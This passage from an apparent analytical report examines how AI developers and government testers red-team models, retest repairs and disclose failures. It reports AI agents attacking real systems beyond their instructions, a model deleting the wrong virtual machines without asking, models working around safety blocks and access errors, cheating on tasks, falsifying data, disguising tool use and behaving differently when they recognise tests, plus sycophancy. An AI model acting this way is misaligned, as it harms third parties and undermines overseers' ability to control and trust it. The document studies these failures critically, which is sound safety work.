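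The comparison also favours Astra, as OpenAI acknowledges. The prompts came from models instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models, so the earlier models were bound to do badly. Someone attacking Astra would look for prompts that work on Astra. A fairer comparison would let attackers adapt to each model, with the same number of attempts. OpenAI also ran a test of this kind, using multi-turn conversations, and reports that Astra again did better than its predecessors. That result is stronger evidence of progress than the 91.5%.

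### When the model has trained on similar material

A test may no longer show whether a repair worked if the developer has trained the model on similar material. Suppose a developer uses one program to write both the training examples and the test questions for the swimming failure. The chatbot may learn to resist the phrases that program tends to produce and still give in to real users, who word things differently. This can happen without any cheating, because reported failures are useful for both training and testing, and a busy team will want to use them for both.

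OpenAI tried to guard against this in its jailbreak tests by taking half of the prompts from an attacking model that it had not used to produce training data. It reports only a combined score of 91.5% for both halves, but even if Astra refused every prompt in the familiar half, it must have refused 83% of the other half. Most of the score therefore can't come from training on the same attacker's prompts, although the two attacking models may write in similar ways.

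The results from Nasr and colleagues are a reason for caution. They tested 12 defences and found none of them robust, including three that relied on training a model to resist a mixture of known attacks in the hope that it would also resist new ones.

The same problem affects tests of what a model can do. After Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, OpenAI worried that the model may have seen test material during training, which is called contamination. OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, so contamination doesn't explain its whole advantage. But the new version will also become less reliable once later models train on public discussions of those flaws.

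### When the model recognises the test

A test can also mislead if the model recognises it, because the model may then not behave as it would in ordinary use. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness" and usually measure it by counting how often a model's written reasoning mentions being tested.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. In later tests, Astra did so in 41.1% of samples at a very high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. GPT-5.5 scored 27.7% in those later tests, well below its earlier 43%, so the figures evidently depend on the version, the settings or the scenarios. It is therefore safer to compare Astra with GPT-5.5 in the later tests than with Sol in the earlier ones. At the same setting, Astra mentioned being tested considerably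 more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Good results are harder to interpret when a model shows awareness that it is being tested. In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Apollo had only three days for its tests, and it concluded that the low rates of bad behaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because there was so much evaluation awareness.

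A model with a low awareness score may still have recognised the test without writing anything about it. Astra's written reasoning is a less reliable guide than that of earlier models, because OpenAI found that Astra often writes very little reasoning and is much better at controlling what it writes. A model can also recognise a test but misunderstand its purpose. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol was completely wrong about what one of Apollo's tests was for in about 70% of samples.

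A model's awareness that it is being tested can even make it look worse. In the UK institute's hacking simulations, Astra often raised the possibility in its reasoning that the environment was fake. If it attacked outside targets only when it had correctly concluded that they were simulated, the results would be much weaker evidence of how it behaves in real situations. The institute was still investigating this when OpenAI published the findings. But in earlier incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before exceeding their instructions, so a model's belief that its environment is simulated offers little protection.

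The problem is probably less serious for jailbreaks, because an attacker who sends the same prompt as a tester is likely to get much the same answer, whether or not the model identifies the prompt as a test. Tests of deception and sabotage are more vulnerable because they are meant to predict how a model behaves when nobody is testing it.

### Held-out tests and production data

Developers can make a pass more informative by keeping the test out of training. OpenAI wrote two of its tests after Astra's training had finished. In one, a second model had just blocked an action as unsafe. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, and Astra never did. In the other, the model being tested was supposed to respect a barrier such as an access error. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

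Astra can't have trained on either test, so these improvements are more convincing than a better score on an old test. The 19% also shows that a new test can find plenty of failures in a model with perfect scores on other tests. But a held-out test works only until the developer starts training on its results, and a model may still recognise it as a test.

Using data from real conversations makes it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI takes past conversations, removes the final turn and has the new model write a replacement, which another model grades. The company tried this with 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models. Astra's replacements received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

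Even here, Astra's reasoning showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations. OpenAI therefore repeated the comparison using only tasks in which neither model had shown such signs. Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags, so awareness is less likely to explain the improvement. It remains a possible explanation, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

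OpenAI also checked the accuracy of these simulations by comparing simulated GPT-5.5 conversations with the model's actual conversations in ChatGPT. The simulated and actual rates typically differed by a factor of about 1.2 for prohibited content and about 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. With errors of that size, testers could detect that a failure had become several times more common, but not that it had become 10% more common.

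Production data is much less useful for rare failures. By the 3/n rule, a failure that happens less than once in about 18,000 tasks could be missing from a sample of 54,218. Most users never attempt a jailbreak, so a sample of ordinary conversations may contain hardly any attempts. The developer therefore still needs people or programs to attack the system.

A developer who receives many jailbreak reports could combine the two approaches by training the model on half of the reports and saving the other half for the retest. The reports should be split by technique, because splitting them by prompt would put near-copies of the same attack in both halves. If the repaired model resists attacks from the first half much better than attacks from the second, the repair probably doesn't generalize far beyond the attacks in its training data.

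## When repeated failures have changed the testing process

A developer can fix a failure well enough to pass every retest without changing its own testing. The next model then goes through the same checks that missed the failure. But in several documented cases, a failure changed what an organisation tests or what can block a release. Nearly all the evidence comes from the organisations that made the changes, much of it from OpenAI.

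### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on its own. One rewarded the model in training for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the combination weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

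OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but the company had no pre-launch test for it. An update did well on automated tests, and the few users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though none named sycophancy. OpenAI went with the users' reactions and launched the update.

More red-teaming of the usual kind might not have helped, because the tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. In this case, the people at risk were ordinary users who enjoyed the answers. OpenAI also had no rule for what to do when experienced testers were uneasy but the metrics looked fine.

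OpenAI monitored early usage over the weekend, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It promised repairs to the model, such as better training and more guardrails, in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 2 May it also promised to change its testing by adding sycophancy tests to the launch process, giving more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes letting volunteers try a model early. It would also treat problems such as deception, hallucination and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' judgement.

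The promised sycophancy test appeared three months later in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of conversations, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052 (lower is better). In early tests on live traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward while training GPT-5, so the fixed test may partly measure how well the model learned to get a good score. The live figures are probably better evidence, though OpenAI calls them preliminary.

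The promise about blocking launches is much harder to check. The GPT-5 sycophancy scores have no pass mark, and outsiders would only learn that a personality problem had stopped a launch if OpenAI told them. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model in October 2025, its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) included results for prohibited content, jailbreaks, image inputs and hallucination, but no sycophancy score. OpenAI may have run the test without publishing the result.

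### Mental health and emotional reliance

OpenAI mentioned research on emotional reliance in its May account of the GPT-4o update, but didn't make that research part of its launch process until almost six months later.

Meanwhile, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT had not always behaved as intended in sensitive situations, and it listed long conversations as an area to improve. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an independent audit of chatbots, cites lawsuit filings that presented the GPT-5 system card as evidence of badly inadequate testing.

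In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025), OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its baseline safety tests for future models. The tests already covered suicide and self-harm. More than 170 clinicians had helped with the work, for example by writing ideal responses and rating the models' answers.

Ordinary testing can miss these conversations because they are rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A trial with 10,000 randomly chosen users would include about seven such people, but the 500 million weekly users that OpenAI reported in the spring would include 350,000.

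On the new tests, the share of acceptable answers rose between the August and October versions of the default model, from 27.3% to 92.6% for mental health and from 50.7% to 97.6% for emotional reliance. However, OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled poorly, which made low scores for the older model likely. As an extreme example, suppose two models each fail in 10% of conversations, but never in the same ones. On a test made only of the first model's failures, the first model scores 0% and the second scores 100%, although neither is safer overall.

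Other measurements suggest a smaller but still substantial improvement. The mental health scores imply about 90% fewer bad answers, but OpenAI estimates a 65% reduction in recent real conversations. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o on difficult mental health conversations found 39% fewer undesirable answers. The clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so part of any score depends on who rates the answers.

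OpenAI has visibly kept this promise. It still reported results on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm for GPT-5.6 and for Astra, ten months after the announcement. By then it was using the simulated users described earlier, partly because models had begun to do too well on some of the previous tests. For Astra, OpenAI also tested emotional reliance separately for users under 18.

### Tests that recent models nearly always passed

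A test is saturated when recent models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. If two models score 99.5% and 99.6% on 1,000 prompts, the difference is a single answer. By August 2025, OpenAI's standard tests for prohibited content were saturated. OpenAI said the tests were no longer useful for detecting small changes in safety, and planned to stop publishing them.

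The replacement, Production Benchmarks, uses harder, realistic conversations that often run to many turns. OpenAI builds it around cases its models don't yet handle well. OpenAI made this change after its staff saw from their own results that the old tests had stopped being useful, not after a scandal.

OpenAI's harder tests showed that the fast version of GPT-5 did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and exploitative sexual content, but the company released it anyway. Its researchers had reviewed the sexual answers by hand and judged the violations to be low in severity, and OpenAI said it would work on both categories. Between the August and October versions, the score for exploitative sexual content rose from 0.785 to 0.910, but the score for threatening hate speech barely moved, from 0.780 to 0.791.

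OpenAI kept using Production Benchmarks for later models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.6 and Astra. The benchmarks' design should delay saturation if the company keeps adding cases that its models get wrong.

OpenAI's prompt injection tests show how quickly a replacement test can become saturated. On one of them, GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 0.649 and GPT-5.5 scored 1.000. OpenAI later replaced that test and a similar one with attacks from GPT-Red, the automated attacker described earlier. It added GPT-Red results to the GPT-5.6 system card on 3 August 2026. A month later, Astra resisted 99.99% of the attacks in which a user tries to override higher-priority instructions, and OpenAI described that test as saturated too.

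### Deployment simulation

A different weakness of collections of difficult cases is that somebody has to notice a kind of failure before adding it. GPT-5.1, for example, developed a habit of using its web browsing tool to do arithmetic and presenting this as a search, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking.

OpenAI developed the tests on past conversations described earlier, which it calls deployment simulation, to catch such surprises. The accompanying paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describes using them to find new kinds of misbehaviour and to estimate how common known kinds will be after release.

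OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes tests on about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the company recorded predictions for 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour in advance and compared them with what happened. For the other models, it made the predictions retrospectively. The median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, although the largest errors were roughly ten times greater. When a behaviour became much more or less common, the simulation predicted the change better than OpenAI's collection of difficult prompts did.

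OpenAI also reports that the simulation would have revealed calculator hacking before release. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than catching it in time would have been, because the researchers already knew there was something to find. OpenAI says the method can't measure failures that occur in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages.

OpenAI says the results have informed its release decisions, but it gives no example of a release it stopped because of them. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulation predicted that prohibited sexual content would increase by 40%, from 0.05% of answers to 0.07%. OpenAI judged that the model still met its safety standard. It could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation too much in the meantime. This was a significant gap, because one of the method's main attractions is that forecasts can be checked after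 release.

Outsiders can use a less accurate version of this method. When OpenAI used 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when it used its own recent data. An outside tester could therefore detect a large increase in a common failure without seeing private conversations.

### Agents that acted on real systems during tests

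In 2026, AI agents in hacking tests at several organisations acted against real targets outside the tests. OpenAI disclosed its incident, an attack on Hugging Face, on 21 July.

Anthropic began reviewing its test records two days later. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A third party had misconfigured the test environment, and the models were deliberately being run without their cyber safeguards. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, in the US Congress, notes that by Anthropic's account the earliest incident dated from April and went undetected for about three months. The office argues that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That may be too strong, but another company's disclosure does seem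 to have prompted the review.

The British government's testers, UK AISI, then had an incident of their own. In 10 of 122 runs of a hacking evaluation, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and contained the incident within about an hour. In *Incident Report*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes AISI's finding that the attempts failed and, as far as AISI knows, caused no real harm.

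OpenAI changed both its controls and its tests. It now monitors all work in which Astra models use tools, including training and evaluations, and the monitoring system alerts people who can stop the work. New models of this kind have to pass alignment tests, which OpenAI calls "blocking", before most employees can use them as coding agents. This is the clearest change to a release rule in any of these cases, although it governs internal use and OpenAI's summary of the tests doesn't include a pass mark. OpenAI also paused work that didn't meet the new rules.

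Besides the decoy test described earlier, OpenAI began to test whether agents contact other agents without permission, based on what it saw in the incident. In one test, an agent with a browsing task can reach a simulated message board that contains instructions to misbehave. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them 52% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the 52% is a poor guide to how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use.

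Anthropic acknowledges that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It has added tests that target the behaviour directly, including a misconfigured hacking challenge with no legitimate solution. It also says the most worrying behaviour remains difficult to identify before release. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the company planned new rules for third-party testers and was moving 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026) lists real-time monitoring and stronger isolation as further measures.

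UK AISI also changed its evaluation protocols because of the incident, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). On 1 October, it published an update on its security changes and the work that remained.

Part of the problem may have been how AISI worded the task. In its technical report, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026), AISI concedes that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do on the internet, and that clearer instructions might have prevented the behaviour. AISI's later simulations of Astra support this: attacks on outside targets became much rarer once the instructions ruled out internet access. But testers can only forbid behaviour they anticipate, and AISI says the need for clearer instructions was not clear in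 advance.

AISI's incident began four days after OpenAI publicly disclosed its own, so disclosure alone did not prevent a recurrence. The tendency also persisted in AISI's simulations of Astra. Better isolation could still prevent real incidents even if the model's behaviour doesn't change, so it is a more dependable response than testing the models for good behaviour.

The table includes the Fable 5 dispute for comparison. The times run from public release or disclosure, except those for Fable 5, which run from the government's order.

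| What failed | Who found it | Apparent trigger | Change in testing | Time taken | Who vouches for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy in GPT-4o | Users and OpenAI | A public release that OpenAI withdrew | Sycophancy tests; behaviour problems can block a launch | 1 week to the promise, about 3 months to published scores | OpenAI |
| Poor answers to users in distress | OpenAI, clinicians and people who sued | Harm to users and public criticism | Emotional reliance and mental health join the baseline tests | Almost 6 months after OpenAI noted the gap | OpenAI, with ratings from clinicians it recruited |
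| Content tests that models nearly always passed | OpenAI | Saturated scores | Production Benchmarks | Not stated | OpenAI |
| Fixed tests that could miss new misbehaviour | OpenAI | Gaps in coverage | Deployment simulation | Not stated | OpenAI |
| Agents acting on real systems | OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI | Incidents involving real targets | Blocking tests before internal use, new tests for overreach, new protocols | About 5 to 6 weeks at the two companies | Each organisation; METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed OpenAI's incident |
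| Narrow jailbreak of Fable 5 | Amazon researchers | Government order | Wider early access promised to government testers | 18 days | Anthropic |

### Releases that went ahead with a known weakness

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 although the UK institute kept finding universal cyber jailbreaks. The company fixed the reported jailbreaks, used over 700,000 hours of chip time to search automatically for others, and promised to keep searching after the launch. OpenAI says it tested its safeguards more intensively than for any earlier release. Its summary of the launch does not mention a new rule that would block a release if testers found another universal jailbreak.

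OpenAI also knew of problems besides jailbreaks. When it simulated the model's use as a coding agent inside the company, seriously unwanted actions were more common with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5, and monitoring of real internal use showed a similar increase. In one case, a user authorised the model to delete three virtual machines. It couldn't find them, so it ran a destructive clean-up on three others without asking. OpenAI published these findings, advised users to supervise the model during long tasks and released it on the grounds that such behaviour was still rare.

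There is a reasonable argument for releasing a model in this condition. An attacker usually has to complete several steps to cause severe harm, and OpenAI says its safeguards put barriers throughout that process. Delaying release also has drawbacks. OpenAI found GPT-5.6 better at finding and fixing software flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, so broad access could help defenders more than attackers.

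The layers help less if they tend to miss the same attacks. Suppose that refusal training, a classifier and account monitoring each miss one attack in ten. If they fail independently, one attack in 1,000 gets past all three. But a disguise that gets an attack past refusal training may also get it past the classifier. If the classifier misses half of the attacks that get past refusal training, and monitoring still fails independently, one attack in 200 gets past all three, five times as many. A developer that relies on layered defenses should therefore publish tests of the whole system as well as each layer.

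The argument also fails when some of the layers are missing. In the incidents at Anthropic and AISI, the testers had turned off the models' cyber safeguards to measure what the models could do. A model that is safe enough to release behind several safeguards may not be safe enough to test without them, so a developer needs separate rules for each case.

A low rate of misbehavior is also not very reassuring if the worst cases are bad enough. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident 12 days after releasing GPT-5.6 and later cited it as an example of how severe this sort of overreach can occasionally become. The incident suggests that a release rule should consider both how often a model misbehaves and the worst action it might plausibly take. It doesn't show that releasing GPT-5.6 was a mistake, because it happened during testing.

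### Why some failures changed the tests

Repeated failures alone explain little of the change in testing. OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy before April 2025, and outside researchers had studied it, but the company added a launch test for it only after a bad release. Repeated jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 led to more repairs and more searching for jailbreaks. The agent incidents are the best evidence that repetition matters, since three organisations reported them within about two weeks and all three changed their testing. But each incident was serious enough that it might have prompted changes on its own, and OpenAI had already begun to respond before the others came to light.

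Public harm is a better explanation, because it preceded the new tests for sycophancy, mental health and agents that exceed their instructions. The order of events is less clear for mental health, because OpenAI had already said on 7 August 2025 that it was consulting clinicians and developing tests for emotional dependency and distress. The legal filings that criticised the GPT-5 system card must have come after that card, so they can't have started the work, though they may have hastened it.

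Government pressure is clearest in the Fable 5 dispute, but cooperation matters too. Anthropic says work with the American and British institutes has materially improved the security of its systems, though this is mainly evidence of better safeguards. OpenAI mentions no government demand in its posts on sycophancy and mental health. The letter from Casar's office cites Anthropic's post of 31 August, so it can't have prompted the changes that post describes. But the letter was a follow-up, and earlier questions from Congress might have had some influence.

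Saturation of older tests led to Production Benchmarks and the new prompt injection tests. It is probably the easiest reason for developers to act on, since engineers can see it in their own results and nobody has to admit to harming anyone. But it leads developers to write harder tests on subjects they already test. For example, a saturated hate speech test would not have prompted OpenAI to test for sycophancy.

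The most plausible explanation is that developers add tests for new subjects after public harm, then make those tests harder once they become saturated. OpenAI added mental health tests after public criticism and later moved to simulated users, partly because of saturation. Deployment simulation fits this pattern less well, because OpenAI developed it to find failures nobody had thought to test for. When repeated findings involve neither public harm nor saturation, developers seem mostly to fix the problems found.

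This reading relies on very few cases, most of them from one company, and on accounts from organisations with reasons to present each change as a prompt and sensible response to a failure. Even when a change followed a failure, the failure may not have caused it. OpenAI was already studying emotional reliance in May 2025 and might have added it to the baseline tests even without the lawsuits.

Publication bias probably makes public harm look like a more important cause of changes in testing than it is. A company whose model fails in front of millions of users has to explain what it will change. If a contractor finds the same jailbreak in four consecutive models and the company quietly adopts a stricter release rule, outsiders may never hear of either. They could also be unaware of private requests from governments. A fairer comparison would start with a list of failures at several developers,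 including those that led to no change, and track what happened after each one. Developers would have to disclose failures that never became public.

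## How testing rounds are recorded and disclosed

Developers record many failures that they never publish, so what outsiders can conclude about a red-teaming round depends on which of its records they can read.

### Where a round leaves a trace

The most detailed record is usually the tester's report of a single failure, including the conversation that produced it. Normally only the tester, the developer's staff, and any government partner the developer chooses to share it with can read it. A bug bounty submission contains similar information but comes from an outsider hoping for a reward, and the bounty's terms often forbid the outsider to show it to anyone else.

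In a safeguards report, a developer combines many findings to argue that a product's defences are good enough for release. OpenAI wrote one for GPT-5.6, and its internal Safety Advisory Group drew on it when advising the company. The public gets a summary that leaves out details attackers might use. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is a redacted version of a similar document, which the company's policy requires. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is Anthropic's name for a set of stricter protections, in this case against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

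A system card is a document about a model or product, usually published at launch. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop, describes system cards as covering intended uses, limitations and the results of red-teaming. It also warns that outsiders can find those results hard to verify. Some cards include a change log of later corrections.

Evaluators also publish their own reports, and a developer's summary may differ from them in emphasis. METR, for instance, caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating unusually often on its software tasks, so it didn't consider its measurement of the model's abilities robust. OpenAI's summary includes this finding and adds the company's view that the cheating may reflect better instruction-following and greater persistence. It also links to METR's full report, so readers can separate METR's finding from OpenAI's interpretation.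 OpenAI's card summarizes the UK institute's attacks on GPT-5.6's safeguards, while Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 quotes the institute's findings at length.

### What an outsider needs to know

If a developer announces that outside experts spent 500 hours attacking its new model and found two jailbreaks, both now fixed, a reader can't tell whether this is a good result.

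The experts may have attacked an early version, or one with different safeguards, so the result may not apply to the released product. Their access also matters, because two jailbreaks found through an ordinary chat window would be more worrying than two that required live classifier scores to find.

A total of 500 hours of testing could mean ten experts for 50 hours each or 1,000 volunteers for half an hour each. In a public challenge that Anthropic ran, four people found a universal jailbreak, and each needed at least an estimated 33 hours, so volunteers working for half an hour would probably have found none. Readers also need to know the number of attempts, because two successes in 20 tries is a much higher success rate than two in 20,000, and whether a success worked on one task or most of them.

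When a developer announces that a failure was "fixed", that could mean it blocked two prompts or redesigned a classifier. Without a description of the repair and the retest, a reader can't tell whether the fix covers only specific prompts or the whole class of failure, or whether anyone tested it. The announcement also leaves out any failures the developer chose not to fix.

The record should also include the testers' instructions, as *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* argues. In the paper's simulations, the kind of harm named in the instructions affected the results about as much as the choice of target model. If nobody asked the testers to look for biological misuse, a lack of biological findings is very weak evidence of safety. A developer that can't publish the exact wording can still describe its main features.

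*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a format in which developers would also disclose whether they had tested earlier versions without reporting the results. Selective publication can mislead readers even when every published result is accurate. If ten firms test a model, three break it, and the developer publishes only the other seven results, the model will appear to have withstood every test.

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a review of earlier exercises, found no standard for what developers disclose. Expert teams seemed to have more time and computing power than crowdworkers, but the developers didn't disclose how much of either. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) contrasts AI red-teaming with the older practice of cybersecurity red-teaming, where testers and the host organisation agree on the goals, the rules and what the testers must report.

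### Three published documents compared

The table compares what two developers published about attacks on their safeguards. For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it covers only the cyber chapter of the card.

| Item | GPT-5.6 card (July 2026) | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card (June 2026) | ASL-3 report (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version tested | A copy of the product for private firms; not stated for each UK round | Stated; most bounty attempts were on Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Stated; the largest tests used earlier classifiers |
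| Testers' access | Described in detail | Described, including limits on bounty participants | Partly described |
| Human effort | A start date and rough duration for private firms; no total hours | Hours or days for several tests | Hours for the people who succeeded, and a total for an earlier exercise |
| Attempts | Not given for human testers | About 102,000 across two bounties | Numbers of people, not attempts |
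| Successes | No count; universal jailbreaks in every UK round | Counts for the bounties; descriptions for most other tests | Four people in the public challenge; no count for the live bounty |
| Repair | Says that OpenAI addressed the findings, not how | None described for the jailbreaks found | General methods, not matched to findings |
| Retest | One automated attack | None for the jailbreaks found | Pooled results on stored attacks |
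| Left open | UK institute expects similar jailbreaks | UK testing unfinished; 5% of tasks in an internal test | General limitations; no list of open findings |

OpenAI is candid about the UK institute's success but gives few numbers. Four private firms began testing on 3 June, five weeks before the release, and OpenAI says it mitigated every problem they found. It doesn't name the firms or say how many problems there were. It also gives no dates for the institute's rounds, so readers can't tell whether the institute had time to attack the last repairs. OpenAI used 700,000 hours of chip time for automated attacks, but this figure has no clear equivalent in hours of human testing.

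Anthropic gives many more numbers. By 5 June, its public bounty had received about 100,000 attempts, which the company believes took around 1,000 hours, or 36 seconds per attempt. Participants found two jailbreaks that each worked on a single task, but no universal one. Anthropic notes that they were attacking Opus 4.8 behind safeguards similar to Fable 5's, lacked the programming access needed for highly automated attacks, and couldn't rewind a conversation after a block. A private bounty on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded.

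The UK institute did better against Fable 5. Within a few hours, its testers found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single prohibited questions about hacking, and after about two more days they could sometimes get it through several steps of an attack. They couldn't reliably complete a long attack and were still trying when Anthropic released the model. Trajectory Labs, a private company, got Opus 4.8 to exploit a flaw in Firefox despite Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's cyber chapter doesn't describe a repair or a retest for either finding.

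Three days after publishing the card, Anthropic wrote that testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. The hours given in the cyber chapter total just over 1,000, most of them spent on Opus 4.8. The US government, the private bounty's participants and Anthropic's own staff may have spent the rest, but the chapter gives no hours for them and outsiders can't check.

A change log can keep a card up to date only if the developer records failures in it as well as corrections. On 11 June, Anthropic recorded a change to a safeguard that limits Fable's use in building rival AI models. On 25 June, it corrected the summary of one risk from "low" to "very low" and fixed a broken link, among other things. By then both models had been offline for almost two weeks because of the government's order, but Anthropic did not mention Amazon's jailbreak in either log entry.

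In a separate news post, Anthropic described that jailbreak, the new classifier and the retest, and wrote that CAISI's researchers "agree" that the safeguards are extraordinarily strong. Infosecurity Magazine reworded this in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reporting that the researchers had "described" the safeguards that way. They may have done so, but readers would need CAISI's own account to know what it tested and for how long.

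Of the three documents, the 2025 report describes the limits of its evidence most carefully. Anthropic warns that its production classifiers may be easier to beat than the ones people attacked in the large tests, because they are smaller and Anthropic aims for fewer false alarms. Of the 339 people who got past the earlier classifiers on the first question, four went on to answer all eight.

Anthropic also published scores for each question, which lets readers check its conclusions. Anthropic says answers from an unprotected model consistently scored much higher than jailbroken ones. This is true of seven questions, but on the second question the jailbroken answers averaged 4.8 and the unprotected ones 4.4. Anthropic averaged only the jailbroken answers that had reached a passing score, which may explain the exception.

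In another experiment, Anthropic measured how much one jailbreak would help an attacker. It asked 24 people without biology experience to plan how to obtain a virus. Eight had only internet search, eight had an unprotected model, and eight had a protected model with the jailbreak. The jailbreak group had an extra day because of technical problems but did no better than the search group. With groups this small, a modest benefit could easily have gone unnoticed, and Anthropic warns against assuming that other jailbreaks would help as little.

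The report is much vaguer about jailbreaks of the newer classifiers. Anthropic says its bounty and other tests revealed several methods, and that it has identified effective remedies. It doesn't say how many of these it had deployed or retested.

The company does give full figures for a more general test of its repairs. It divided about 16,000 red-teaming prompts by date and trained a classifier on variations of the earlier half. The success rate of the later prompts fell from 11% to 0.53%, while the false alarm rate on some advanced biology material rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Because the later prompts came from the same exercise, the result may overstate how well the method works against people who did not take part in it.

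### How outside researchers report failures

According to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks found independently. Both authors have first-hand experience and a stake in the matter, since Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers.

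OpenAI and Anthropic each run a bounty for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. In 2025, Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, depending on how many questions it worked on and how good the answers were.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Anthropic's bounty terms, which bar participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without the company's consent. OpenAI's agreement restricts disclosure of all prompts, answers, findings and communications. The companies also judge the submissions, using criteria that researchers can't see. If a company rejects a serious finding, the researcher who found it can't publish the evidence to challenge the decision.

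Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is less restrictive, but it pays nothing. Anyone can submit without a non-disclosure agreement, publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected developers. Anthropic has also published its draft severity framework and a list of what Fable's cyber classifiers should and shouldn't block, so researchers can see in advance that, for example, getting the model to reveal its standing instructions doesn't count. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to the government's intervention in June and want the same terms for weapons-related jailbreaks.

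Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google says that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines, and it relies on feedback buttons in its products for reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found that they could report a single bad answer but not describe a technique. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He says he received only an automated reply.

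Researchers can also lose their accounts for searching for jailbreaks. The search usually breaks the developer's usage policy, and promises not to penalise good-faith security research may not clearly cover it. OpenAI may restrict or ban users who repeatedly try to chain exploits together, and a safeguard tester would do much the same thing. OpenAI acknowledges that its systems may flag valuable defensive work and offers wider access to people it has vetted, but an unknown researcher could lose an account before qualifying.

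When a jailbreak works on several companies' models, it isn't clear whether someone who reports it through one company's bounty is allowed to warn the others. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) presents FLARE-AI, an open-source tool meant to send one report to everyone who needs it. When the tool was released in July, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports.

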